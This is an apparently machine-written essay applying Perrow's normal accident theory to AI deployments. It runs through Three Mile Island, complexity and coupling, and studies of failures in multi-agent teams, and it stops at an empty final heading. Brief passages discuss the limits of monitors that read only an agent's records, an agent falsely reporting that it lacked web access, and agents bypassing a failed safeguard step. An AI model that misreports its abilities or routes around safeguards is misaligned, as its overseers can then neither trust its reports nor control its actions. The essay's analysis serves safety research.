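# Tight Coupling and Interactive Complexity as Predictors of Dangerous AI Deployments

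## System accidents and the question they raise about AI

Normal accident theory is an account of why some hazardous technologies have serious accidents even when competent people run them. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed it after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, and set it out in full in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984, enlarged edition 1999). He traced such accidents to the way a system's parts connect. In some systems, the parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned, and a failure spreads before anyone can work out what is happening. Perrow argued that these systems will eventually have accidents, and that better operators and more safety equipment cannot change that.

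The theory raises the practical question of whether the number of AI systems in use or the kind of system each one enters is the better guide to where catastrophe is likely. Suppose a million AI systems draft letters and tidy spreadsheets, each for a different person who can throw away a bad result, while a few dozen help run power grids and chemical plants. The million will make far more mistakes in total, but most will stop with the person who sees them. A mistake by one of the few dozen may set off a second failure in equipment that its designers thought was separate. On Perrow's account, whether a mistake can spread in this way matters more than how many AI systems are in use.

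### Three Mile Island

The reactor at Three Mile Island Unit 2, in Pennsylvania, used two loops of water. The primary loop, which was under high pressure, carried heat from the core to the steam generators. There the heat turned water in the secondary loop into steam, which drove the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, which held both water and steam, cushioned pressure changes in the primary loop.

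At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed the secondary loop stopped. Water had probably leaked through a faulty valve in that loop's purification equipment and produced a false control signal. *Book Review Normal Accidents*, a university summary of Perrow's book, puts the leak at perhaps a cup. The turbine shut down, and the reactor followed within seconds. A reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down because its radioactive fission products keep giving off heat, at first about 6 percent of the normal output.

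Emergency pumps started to replace the lost flow, but they were pumping against two closed valves. Workers had shut the valves for a test two days earlier and apparently never reopened them. A repair tag hid one of the lights that showed the valves were closed, and eight minutes passed before an operator noticed.

Meanwhile the primary loop grew hotter and its pressure rose. A relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened, as it should have, but stuck open when the pressure fell, and cooling water poured out through it. A light in the control room indicated that the valve had closed, but it showed only whether the signal to close had been sent. The plant had added the light only after an earlier failure of the same valve.

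Perrow's four failures were the stopped pumps, the closed valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading light, and all four occurred within thirteen seconds. In his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* (2001), Perrow wrote that three of them had happened before, that the fourth was the failure of a newly installed safety device, and that the crew could easily have handled any one alone. A week after the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instead listed six possible human, design and mechanical failures in *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979). Perrow's argument holds with either count, because it depends only on there having been several failures that interacted.

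The operators' next actions made matters worse. The vessel that held the core had no gauge for its water level. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that the vessel was always full in normal operation, so the designers had seen no need for one. The crew instead judged the water in the core by the level in the pressurizer. But as the pressure dropped, water around the core turned to steam and pushed other water up into the pressurizer. The level there rose while the core was being uncovered, and the operators wrongly took this accurate reading to mean that the core had enough water.

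Their training had also taught them to fear a full pressurizer. Once the tank fills with water, which the operators called "going solid", no steam is left to absorb shocks, and pipes can break. When emergency pumps forced cold water into the primary loop and the level climbed, the operators cut back the flow, which left the core with too little water. Later the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were moving steam as well as water, and the operators turned them off.

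Several other instruments might have helped the crew see what was happening. The drain pipe below the relief valve was hot, but the valve had leaked for weeks and the crew was used to high readings there. The computer's printout fell an hour and a half behind events. So many alarms were sounding that the operators had to switch some off. The leak lasted about 140 minutes and drained some 32,000 gallons, a third of the coolant. Perrow credited a new arrival's insight, about two hours into the accident, with preventing a complete meltdown.

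More than half the core melted, but very little radiation reached the public. The NRC estimates that the roughly two million people in the area received an average of 1 millirem above the usual background dose, compared with about 6 millirem from a chest X-ray, and it reports no detectable health effects.

### Why Perrow blamed the system

The President's Commission that investigated the accident found fault with everyone, but named the operators' "inappropriate actions" as the major cause. Babcock & Wilcox, which built the reactor, blamed the operators outright. Perrow, who had written a paper for the commission, came to the opposite view. In his book he wrote, "The system caused the accident, not the operators," which *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes as typical of his outlook.

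Perrow's reasons, which he gave in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), concern what the crew could have known and when. They had to decide whether to cut the emergency flow before they could tell whether they had a leak, or what kind. Perrow called most such mistakes "retrospective errors" because the judgment becomes an error only once the outcome is known. When operators break a rule and succeed, nobody investigates, so they get no credit for it.

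The best evidence for this view comes from another plant. In September 1977, at Davis-Besse in Ohio, the same type of relief valve stuck open, the pressurizer level rose, and the operators cut back the emergency flow. The plant was running at about nine percent of capacity, and the crew found the fault before the core was damaged. The crews at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island had read the same signals in the same way, which is hard to blame on individual carelessness. After the Davis-Besse incident, engineers at Babcock & Wilcox drafted a warning to other plants, but their colleagues delayed it for months, partly because some experts feared that leaving the flow on would let the pressurizer fill. The operators at Three Mile Island had minutes to settle a question that specialists had left unresolved for months. After the accident there, the company sent out new instructions, but these proved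 dangerous at another plant several months later, and the company moved back towards the old ones.

Davis-Besse also counts against Perrow. It happened eighteen months before Three Mile Island, and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority had independently described much the same sequence in a memo that reached the NRC in November 1977, so some people had foreseen the accident. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) calls it a common misconception that disasters such as Three Mile Island come from inherently unforeseeable interactions. It argues that the hazards were well known, and that social, political and economic pressures kept anyone from acting. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) complements Perrow's reading by pointing to years of informal workarounds at the plant, which left important information with people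 who had no authority to use it.

Perrow answered that warnings stand out only after an accident, because utilities were sending the NRC about 2,000 event reports a year, and that an instruction about one kind of leak helps only a crew that knows it has that kind. This is persuasive about the operators but much less so about Babcock & Wilcox, which had had a memo on this very mistake for more than a year. There is good evidence that the crew could not have understood the accident in time, but Perrow's claim that nobody could have prevented it goes further than his evidence.

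### System accidents, component failures and catastrophes

A system accident, which Perrow also called a normal accident, happens when several failures interact in a way that designers and operators did not foresee. In a component failure accident, one part fails, or several fail in a foreseeable sequence. Component failure accidents are far more common, and Perrow considered them preventable. Either kind of accident can be minor or severe, because the distinction depends on how the failures combine.

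Perrow called system accidents "normal" because the possibility of them is inherent in the system, and he denied that the word described their frequency. "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once," he wrote. He seems to have come to think they were less common. In 1981 he described them as infrequent "but far from rare", while in the book he called them uncommon, even rare. Either way, a plant that runs for twenty years without a system accident does not refute him, which makes the theory hard to test.

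A catastrophe is an accident that does harm on a very large scale. Perrow had in mind systems that could kill hundreds of people at once or contaminate large areas of land. Three Mile Island was a system accident but not a catastrophe. In 1984 a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, released a toxic cloud that killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, by the estimates Perrow cited. He did not count this catastrophe as a system accident, because designers, managers and workers had all made large, avoidable mistakes. He said the same of the Chernobyl explosion, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill.

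Bhopal led Perrow to ask why there had been only one such disaster, when hundreds of chemical plants could have produced another. He answered that a catastrophe requires much more than an accident. It also takes a large quantity of something toxic or explosive, wind in the wrong direction or a spark, and people nearby who get no warning. The US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that had the potential to become another Bhopal, but the other conditions were never all present. In 1974 an explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant in England wrecked part of the nearby town, but it was a Saturday, and most of the townspeople were out shopping. A system's structure may therefore make an accident likely, while the severity of the accident depends on the system's hazard (the harmful state or release it could produce) and the number of people in reach.

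Applying these ideas to AI requires a unit to count. The unit here is the deployment, meaning one AI system used in one operating setting. If a hospital uses a language model to sort incoming patients and a grid operator uses the same model to schedule repairs, those are two deployments, and they may differ completely in structure. Kroll and colleagues define an "AI system" to include the people, procedures and incentives around the model, since a model that scores well on every benchmark can still be part of an unsafe whole. So nobody can judge a deployment's risk from the model alone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly says that applying Perrow's theory to a particular deployment requires an account of the interactions that matter there.

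### The two properties and Perrow's chart

Interactive complexity is the degree to which a system's parts can affect one another in unplanned, unfamiliar or hidden ways. Tight coupling is the absence of delay, slack or substitutes between the parts, so that a failure in one quickly affects the next. One example of complexity at Three Mile Island was that the pressurizer level rose because the core was losing water. The tight coupling came partly from the reactor's design. Steam generators in this type of reactor could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with the 15 or 30 minutes Perrow gave for other designs.

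Perrow charted systems by these two properties. Interactions run from linear on the left to complex on the right. Linear interactions follow the expected sequence and stay understandable even when something fails. Coupling runs from loose at the bottom to tight at the top. Four of his examples illustrate the chart's quadrants.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear plant |
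| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line | University |

When part of a dam fails, engineers can understand what has happened but may be unable to stop it, because the failure brings down other parts. A university is full of unexpected interactions, and Perrow thought it benefits from them. It also has plenty of room for recovery, because another teacher can take the class and a dean can delay or retract a bad decision. On an assembly line, a breakdown in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with one near the end, and the work can wait during repairs. Only the nuclear plant combines hidden interactions with no time to sort them out, and Perrow expected system accidents in that quarter of the chart.

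The examples show that complexity in Perrow's sense has little to do with advanced technology or a large number of parts. Complexity and coupling are also matters of degree. Even the most complex system consists mainly of linear interactions, and a system can move across the chart. For example, air traffic control became less tightly coupled when new technology let controllers keep aircraft in narrow, separate lanes. Perrow placed the systems by his own judgment, and how well his placements match accident records has to be measured.

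### Two forms of the claim

The claim that structure matters more than number has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, once we know how complex and tightly coupled the systems using AI are, counting deployments does not help us predict catastrophe. In the weak form, knowing the structure improves a prediction based on number. If two groups of deployments are equal in number and hazard, the group in complex and tightly coupled systems will have more serious accidents.

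Perrow's own work already casts doubt on the strong form. In 1981 he counted at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents in the American nuclear industry and expected about sixteen more in the next five years, which he calculated as four hundred years of operation across all the plants. That forecast multiplies a rate by the number of plants, so twice as many plants of the same kind would have doubled it. Perrow also classed dams as linear, yet by his figure the Vaiont dam disaster in Italy killed 3,000 people, so catastrophes are not confined to one quarter of the chart. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), an early attempt to apply the theory to AI, links normal accidents to complexity and coupling, but also states that any system will produce them at a large enough scale.

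The weak form survives both objections but could still fail. It would fail if people could not rate a system's complexity and coupling before an accident, since a rating made afterwards cannot predict it. It would also fail if another factor explained the accidents instead, and there are three main candidates. Researchers who study high-reliability organizations credit training and a constant concern with safety with preventing accidents, and Dietterich (2018) applied their work to AI in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) take a systems approach in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* and hold that engineers can design many hazards out. Barkett and colleagues hold that organizations under pressure drift into accepting danger.

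## Interactive complexity and what an AI component adds to it

A system's interactive complexity depends on the kinds of interaction it allows. Perrow called an interaction complex if nobody intended it, or if designers intended it but operators meet it too rarely to recognize it. According to AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, a system is interactively complex when no single operator can immediately foresee the consequences of an action.

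An unplanned interaction is not complex if everyone can foresee it. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow described a crane operator who sees that the cable has failed and that the load is about to drop on a boiler. The event is not part of any production sequence, but it is easy to understand, and operators can usually avoid carrying loads over the boiler.

### Perrow's eight attributes

In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow listed eight attributes of complex systems and gave each an opposite that is typical of linear ones.

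| Complex systems | Linear systems | Meaning of the complex attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | Spatial segregation | Unrelated parts are close enough to affect each other |
| Common-mode connections | Dedicated connections | Several functions depend on one shared part |
| Interconnected subsystems | Segregated subsystems | A change in one subsystem reaches others |
| Limited substitutions | Easy substitutions | Few other parts, materials or people can fill in |
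| Feedback loops | Few feedback loops | An output comes back and alters an earlier step |
| Multiple and interacting controls | Single-purpose, segregated controls | Adjusting one control changes the effect of another |
| Indirect information | Direct information | Operators have to infer the system's state |
| Limited understanding | Extensive understanding | People know that a process works but not fully why |

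Perrow illustrated proximity with an oil tanker, the *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which grazed a submerged wreck in the Mississippi because the charts were wrong. The gash happened to open where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat and leaked past a shaft seal into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. A trained fire crew later opened a door, met a series of explosions and mistook them for more oil vapour exploding. Three small gas tanks, stored there as empties, had burst in the heat. The oil tank and the engine room were not connected in the ship's design, so a diagram of its intended flows would not have shown the danger.

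Other attributes come from making a system more efficient. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one, which saves fuel but creates a feedback loop. In one plant that Perrow described, operators lowered the fuel pressure during start-up and judged the result indirectly, from a temperature reading. Nobody fully understood the process, and the engineers learned only after a serious failure that, at some pressures, the extra fuel passed through unburned and left the reading unchanged.

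The list has no weights, so two people could agree on every attribute of a system and still disagree about how complex it is overall.

### Counting possible interactions

People often convey a system's complexity by counting the combinations of its parts. A system with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 possible triples. With 100 parts, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and one more part adds 100 pairs and 4,950 triples. No design team can examine them all, so large systems can have interactions that nobody anticipated.

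But these totals are the same for any 100 parts, however they are connected. An assembly line with 100 stations also has 4,950 pairs of stations, and only 99 of those pairs are neighbours that pass work along. The stations in most of the other pairs cannot affect each other.

Suppose a system has 100 parts, and each fails on one day in a thousand, independently of the rest. Two parts will fail on the same day a little under twice a year. If one pair in a thousand can interact harmfully, a harmful coincidence will happen about once in 550 years, but if one pair in ten can, it will happen every five or six years. The risk differs a hundredfold even though the number of parts is the same. A common-mode connection, such as a shared power supply, raises the risk further because its failure can disable both parts of a pair at once.

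A system can also be hard to build without being complex in Perrow's sense. He wrote that the production of fighter planes and pharmaceuticals is "anything but simple, though it is linear."

### Complexity inside a model and complexity around it

In Perrow's theory, the billions of parameters in a large language model (the numbers that training adjusts) all sit inside one component. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a commentary that applies the theory to aviation, takes interactive complexity to mean the complexity of the interfaces between parts. On this reading, a huge model that reads postcodes for a letter-sorting machine adds almost no interactive complexity, because a misread letter lands in the wrong tray. But even a ten-line program that restarts servers may add a great deal if every service in a hospital depends on those servers.

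Opacity, meaning that people cannot tell how a model reached its output, is the harder case. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025), a conceptual paper without experiments, treats opacity and the structure of interactions as separate dimensions of risk. *The Missing Variable* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) argues that opacity does affect a system's complexity, because a trained model follows rules that no programmer wrote.

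These positions are compatible. Opacity stays inside the component as long as someone can check each output against an independent source before anything else uses it. It becomes system complexity when other parts act on unchecked outputs, or when several functions rely on the same model. Designers then cannot predict which of the model's errors will coincide with which other failures.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the source has to be independent. Suppose two runs leave identical records, but only one has drifted from its goal. A monitor that reads only the record must give the same verdict on both, so it will be wrong about one, and adding more monitors of the same record does not help. The paper gives the example of a bibliography reference, which looks the same whether or not the cited work exists. Even the simple relief-valve light at Three Mile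 Island had this fault. It gave the same indication whether the valve had closed or stuck open, so the crew needed a separate measurement to tell which had happened.

### What an AI component changes

Proximity is mainly about physical layout, which an AI component rarely changes. But programs can also be close to each other in the sense that they share a network, a data store or a set of passwords. An AI agent with access to a company's email, customer database and payment system puts all three within one step of each other.

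AI often adds common-mode connections. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn of "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs. A second model may therefore be a poor check on the first. Perrow described a similar problem in nuclear engineering, citing E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who blamed potential common-mode failures on added complexity. Perrow noted that engineers had often added that complexity to prevent such failures.

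AI agents also tend to connect subsystems that used to be separate. In an example from Reid and colleagues, an agent that processes new employees has to coordinate with other agents that grant computer access and set up payroll. If people used to pass this information along, they could notice something odd. When the agents message each other directly, nobody has that chance unless the designers add a check.

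An AI component can make substitution easier or harder. A general-purpose model can stand in for a broken program or an absent worker. But as Li and colleagues note, automation gives people less practice while leaving them the hardest cases, so human substitutes who were easy to find in the first year may be unavailable by the fifth.

A feedback loop forms whenever a model's output returns as its input, as when an agent works through a long task. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which early errors raised the error rate at later steps in models that answered without first reasoning at length. One model that did reason at length was still fairly accurate at the hundredth turn. Better models may therefore reduce the effect of a feedback loop, though the loop is still there.

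Adding safeguards to an AI component increases the number of controls in a system. Flehmig and colleagues analysed a system for fuelling ships with liquid hydrogen. An AI system predicts whether leaking hydrogen will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds, so that operators can act before an automatic emergency shutdown. A safeguarded design adds a monitor for the AI system and a guard that checks its input data. The standard risk calculation favours these additions because they reduce missed warnings. But the AI system, the monitor and the operators' own judgment may then all conflict, and operators need more training to decide between them. Flehmig and colleagues compared the designs only on paper, so their work shows how safeguards could raise risk, but not how often they do.

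The hydrogen system also shows how AI can improve the information operators have, since it warns them of a danger about three minutes in advance. At Three Mile Island, an estimate of the water level in the core would have helped the crew a great deal, provided the software didn't infer it from the misleading pressurizer level. An AI summary can make the system easier to understand when it is shown alongside the instruments, but it makes information less direct when it replaces them.

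Adding an AI component usually makes a system harder to understand, because people know less about why a trained model behaves as it does than about why a program written line by line does.

An AI component can still make the whole system more linear. Perrow observed that most industries reduce complexity over time, and he considered the jet engine more linear than the piston engine it replaced. A model that takes over the work of several interacting controls could have a similar effect. The outcome depends heavily on the boundaries designers set. Dulac and colleagues attribute the safety of air traffic control partly to its division into sectors that do not interact, with carefully limited handoffs between them. An AI system confined to one sector would preserve that arrangement. A single system that adjusted traffic across all the sectors might be more efficient, but it would connect sectors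 that the designers had deliberately separated.

### A drug cabinet that stopped responding

Conventional automation can produce interactive complexity without AI. In *Automation, Interaction, Complexity, and Failure*, Wears and Cook reconstructed a case in which a drug-dispensing unit in a busy emergency department stopped working just as a critically ill patient needed it.

The hospital dispensed nearly all its drugs from 40 computer-controlled cabinets, which shared a general-purpose network with other hospital systems. On the wards, a safety interlock released a drug only if the hospital's information system held a pharmacist-approved order. The emergency department did not use the interlock because its staff could not wait for approval.

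About two weeks before the incident, a hardware failure during an upgrade brought down the information system. Pharmacy staff switched off the interlock so that ward nurses could still get drugs, and switched it on again once the system was back. When the system crashed again, they began switching the interlock off again. This involved exchanging messages about every item in every cabinet, and this time it set off a storm of messages that left the cabinets too busy to respond. The staff had assumed the emergency department was safe because its cabinets did not use the interlock.

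About half an hour later, a nurse went to get drugs for a patient in severe respiratory distress. The screen displayed "Printer not available", and the keyboard did nothing. The cabinet had a bypass for such occasions, but the pharmacist decided against using it because the drawers had no labels. Staff searched other cabinets, opened the emergency cart and sent runners to the main pharmacy one floor below. All the drugs arrived within half an hour of the emergency, and the patient later went home. Nobody found out what caused the message storm, or why that cabinet did not recover when most of the others did.

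This case has several of Perrow's attributes. The network was a common-mode connection, the error message was indirect information about the fault, and the unexplained storm showed the staff's limited understanding. The cabinets were a mature product that the hospital considered reliable. Tests of a single cabinet would probably have missed the problem, because it arose between systems that everyone thought were separate.

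The hospital's management was also at fault. It had planned little for failures and had dismissed safety objections from nurses and emergency doctors as obstruction. Those critics could reasonably have predicted that a cabinet would fail one day, but they could hardly have predicted that the cause would be an interlock it did not use. Preventing harm may require predicting only that a failure will happen. As Dulac and colleagues point out, a ship can carry lifeboats without anyone foreseeing every way it might sink. Labels on the drawers would have helped no matter what had stopped the cabinet.

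### Failures in teams of AI agents

Teams of AI agents, in which several models divide up a task and exchange messages, show more directly how AI components interact. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected complete logs of 1,642 runs from seven frameworks for building these teams. The tasks included programming, mathematics and general office-style work. Failure rates ranged from 41 to 86.7 percent, depending on the framework and the test.

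Six experts first read about 150 traces, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, and sorted what had gone wrong into 14 failure modes, called the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Three annotators refined the definitions until their labels agreed closely, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model scored 0.77 against the human experts and then labelled the full collection.

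| Category | Share of failures | Most common modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognizing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task (11.8%) |
| Between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Verification | 24% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

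The 32 percent figure is too high as a measure of failures between agents because it includes failures that a single agent can have alone. Excluding cases where an agent's action does not match its own reasoning lowers the share to about 19 percent. Also excluding cases where an agent drifts off task leaves about 12 percent for failures that clearly need two agents, such as withholding information or ignoring another agent's input.

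A failure mode can be common without causing many failed tasks. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to newer models and found that one of them, Gemini 3 Flash, repeated steps in 71 percent of its failed runs but also in 59 percent of its successful ones. Incorrect checking was much more strongly associated with failure, occurring in 66 percent of failed runs and 14 percent of successful ones.

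Most failures in MAST come from the team's design, poor checking or one agent's own lapse, rather than from handoffs. The smaller group that clearly needs two agents looks more like bad handoffs than complex interactions. In one trace, an agent managing a phone service did not tell its supervisor what format a username needed, the supervisor did not ask, and the login failed repeatedly. Any designer could have anticipated this failure between two adjacent parts. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) supports this reading. From a small set of case studies, it concludes that a team's specification may be enough to predict which MAST failures the team will show. If so, those failures are not complex in Perrow's sense, because designers can predict them.

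More recent agents have the same weakness. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,500 runs with models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent worked for a different person or organization and had files that the others could not see. No agent in any run went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. Agents made checks only where the rules of the exchange forced them to. One agent reported that it had no web access because its browser tool was off, although it could have fetched pages with a script. When a team accepted a false report like that, it stopped trying. The error spread, but along a simple path, and a compulsory check would have stopped it.

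There is also some evidence of real complexity. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that lead agents in larger teams more often submitted their work before the others had replied, as messages set off loops and delays among the rest of the team. *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite of tests for agent teams, found that faulty runs often finish without any error signal, and that AI judges given the same output and the correct answer can disagree about what went wrong. People supervising such a team would have indirect information and limited understanding, even if the original mistake was ordinary.

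Cemri and colleagues also compared two frameworks that organize agents differently, using the same programming tasks. MetaGPT passes work along an assembly line, while ChatDev has pairs of agents hold long conversations at each phase. MetaGPT had 60 to 68 percent fewer failures of design and of coordination between agents, as Perrow would expect of a more linear system. But it had 1.56 times as many verification failures, and the frameworks differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of linearity.

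MAST also records failures one at a time, whereas a system accident involves several failures that do harm only in combination. To find these, researchers could take failed runs with two or more errors and repeat each run several times, correcting a different error each time and leaving the others in place. If correcting any one of the errors made the task succeed, the failures had interacted, as they did at Three Mile Island, but if only one particular correction did, the cause was a single component's failure.

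## Tight coupling and how fast failures spread

Failures can combine only if they reach each other before someone stops them, and coupling determines how much time and room people have to do that. Perrow took the term from mechanics, where tight coupling means "no slack or buffer or give between two items" (quoted from his book in the online essay *when accidents are normal*). In *Normal Accidents*, he wrote that in a tightly coupled system the process runs very fast and people cannot turn it off, they cannot isolate the failed parts, or they have no other safe way to keep production going. A disturbance then spreads for at least some time, and operators may make it worse because they do not yet know what the problem is.

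### Perrow's attributes of coupling

The list of attributes in *Accidents, Normal* comes down to five contrasts.

| Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|
| Work cannot wait | Work can wait |
| The steps have a fixed order | People can change the order |
| Only one method reaches the goal | Other methods also work |
| Supplies, equipment and staff have little slack | Supplies, equipment and staff have slack |
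| Buffers and substitutes exist only where designers put them | People can also improvise buffers and substitutes |

A chemical reaction may finish almost at once, so nobody can postpone the next step as they could on an assembly line. Managers looking for savings often cut slack first. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives the example of a highly optimized global supply chain, in which a minor disruption could grow into a rapid collapse.

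People can improvise in a tightly coupled system, but only to a limited extent. At Three Mile Island, the operators kept water moving with two pumps that weren't designed to cool the core or withstand such intense radiation. One failed quickly, but the other ran for days, until the water could circulate by itself. Perrow also warned that designers of loosely coupled systems count on people to improvise and leave out even obvious safety devices.

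Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that Perrow treated coupling as a single property. Engineers distinguish several types, including time, control, data and structural coupling. Roughly, two parts have time coupling if one must act within a certain time of the other, as when a backup pump has to start before a boiler runs dry. They have control coupling if one tells the other what to do, and data coupling if one relies on the other's information. Structural coupling comes from how the parts are built together, as with two tanks that share a wall.

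The type matters because each needs a different remedy. An extra hour may be enough when a pump is late, but it won't correct a wrong number unless someone uses the time to check it.

### Speed, connections and autonomy

Tight coupling depends on how long a failure takes to spread compared with how long people or safety devices need to stop it. People easily confuse this with speed. A metal press may stamp twice a second, but if a guard reliably stops it whenever a hand comes near, a mistake goes no further. A reactor that has shut down is slower but more tightly coupled, because its remaining heat fades over days and nobody can switch it off.

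A system can be well connected without being tightly coupled. Before 2000, many people feared that computers would misread the new date and bring down the systems that depended on them. Many systems did fail, including cash machines and traffic lights, but the failures stayed isolated. Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought, although he also credited the huge repair effort beforehand and the people watching for trouble.

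Machine autonomy is also different from tight coupling. An AI agent may rewrite a company's website overnight without asking anyone, but the coupling is loose if staff can restore the old version in the morning before the new one does any harm. A process run by hand can still be tightly coupled, because a worker who opens the wrong valve may have no way to get the chemical back into the tank.

### A toy model of a cascade

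A model with invented numbers shows why losing a little reaction time can matter a lot. Suppose that each failed part threatens three others, and that operators prevent a share *c* of those failures. Each failure then causes an average of *R* = 3(1 − *c*) new ones. If operators prevent 80 percent, *R* is 0.6, so one failure leads on average to 0.6 more, those lead to 0.36 more, and so on. The average total, including the first failure, is 1/(1 − *R*), or 2.5 parts.

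| Share caught | New failures per failure (*R*) | Average size of a cascade |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.6 | 2.5 parts |
| 70% | 0.9 | 10 parts |
| 60% | 1.2 | No limit until the system runs out of parts |

The threshold is *R* = 1, where each failure causes one more on average. If each failure threatens three parts, operators reach this threshold by catching two thirds of the failures. If they catch a smaller share, a cascade can keep growing. For example, if they catch 60 percent, with each failure caught independently, about 44 percent of cascades keep growing and the rest die out by chance.

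The share of failures that operators catch depends on how long they have to react. Suppose that they take ten minutes on average to catch a failure, and that the chance of catching it is the same in every minute. They catch 80 percent if they have about 16 minutes before the failure spreads, 70 percent if they have 12, and 60 percent if they have 9. Cutting the time from 16 minutes to 12 makes the average cascade four times as large, and cutting it to 9 lets the average grow without limit. Someone who extrapolated from the first cut would badly underestimate the effect of the second.

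Cutting connections between parts also helps. If each failed part threatened only two others, operators would need to catch only half the failures to stay below the threshold. If they caught 60 percent, the average cascade would be 5 parts.

The model overestimates real operators because it keeps their success rate constant. At Three Mile Island, every new failure set off more alarms for the same few people. *The Concept of Slack*, a slide presentation, cites Rudolph and Repenning (2002) for the point that a system with less slack loses resilience to further interruptions. A crew that catches 80 percent of failures on a quiet day might therefore catch fewer than two thirds partway through an accident.

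### Was air traffic control ever tightly coupled?

Air traffic control is hard to classify as tightly or loosely coupled. A jet cannot stop in mid-air while a controller thinks, and at cruising height it covers six or seven miles a minute. Yet *The United States Air Traffic System* (La Porte, 1988) reported that American controllers handled aircraft 73 million times in 1980 without a mid-air collision.

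Perrow thought that air traffic control had probably started out complex and tightly coupled and had since become less so. Researchers on high-reliability organizations, including La Porte, later cited it against him as a complex and tightly coupled system with very few accidents. Leveson and colleagues reply that both sides used the term "tightly coupled" too vaguely. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled. Controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake before it becomes dangerous. Different types of flight have their own airspace, and cockpit devices warn pilots who come too close to another aircraft or the ground.

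La Porte's own 1988 paper partly supports them. He described the air traffic system as "relatively disjointed" and contrasted it with railways, power grids and telephone networks, which he called compact and tightly coupled. One reason was that a pilot can act more independently than a train driver.

His paper also shows how little slack there was. At high altitude, controllers had to keep aircraft five miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. A jet crosses five miles in about 45 seconds, and two jets flying towards each other close that gap in about half the time. A controller who allowed three moderate breaches in a career lost the job. But managers pressed for spacing just above the legal minimum because they wanted to fit in as much traffic as possible.

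Much of the disagreement comes from confusing a physical process with the system people build to control it, a distinction Leveson and colleagues insist on. Flight is tightly coupled because an aircraft in the air cannot wait for long. The air traffic control system adds slack by spacing aircraft out and holding some on the ground. Perrow's list does not settle how to count this slack, since it treats reliance on designed-in buffers as a mark of tight coupling. It is more useful to rate the system as it runs, including its buffers, because they determine whether someone can still correct a mistake. The rating then has to change if growing traffic uses up the buffers.

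Dulac and colleagues argue that a safe, loosely coupled air traffic system supports Perrow's theory. It does only if people rated the coupling without looking at the system's accident record. In a footnote quoted by Leveson and colleagues, Perrow admitted that he might have assumed air traffic control was loosely coupled because it had few accidents. Anyone rating it today could avoid this problem by measuring the time between a controller's mistake and a collision, and the time it takes to correct the mistake.

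### What an AI component does to coupling

AI can tighten or loosen a system on every one of Perrow's attributes. It removes a delay when a program immediately acts on a model's output that a clerk would once have read first. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) mentions children who used Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, to order toys without their parents realizing. The speech recognition was coupled to a credit card. AI can also give operators more time, as the hydrogen-leak predictor does by warning them early.

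A conventional program follows the same steps in the same order, and it stops if one of them fails. An AI agent can often change the order or find another method, which makes the work more loosely coupled. This flexibility is risky when the failed step is a safeguard, because the agent may bypass it.

AI's effect on slack depends on what managers do with the time it saves. A hospital that uses AI to write its discharge letters could give doctors more time for each patient, or it could employ fewer doctors. Employing fewer doctors leaves fewer people to take over when the software fails, and budget cuts make that choice more likely.

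AI has also removed some buffers. Bianchi and colleagues describe how early translation programs worked in separate stages, with checks that could catch an error before it reached the next stage. A single neural network now does the whole job without those checks. A general-purpose model is a handy substitute, but if every department relies on the same company's model, none can help the others during an outage.

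Teams of AI agents now feed one model's output into another all the time. In 2023 Bianchi and colleagues judged that AI models were not yet tightly coupled, because few systems did this, but that judgment is out of date.

### Error cascades among AI agents

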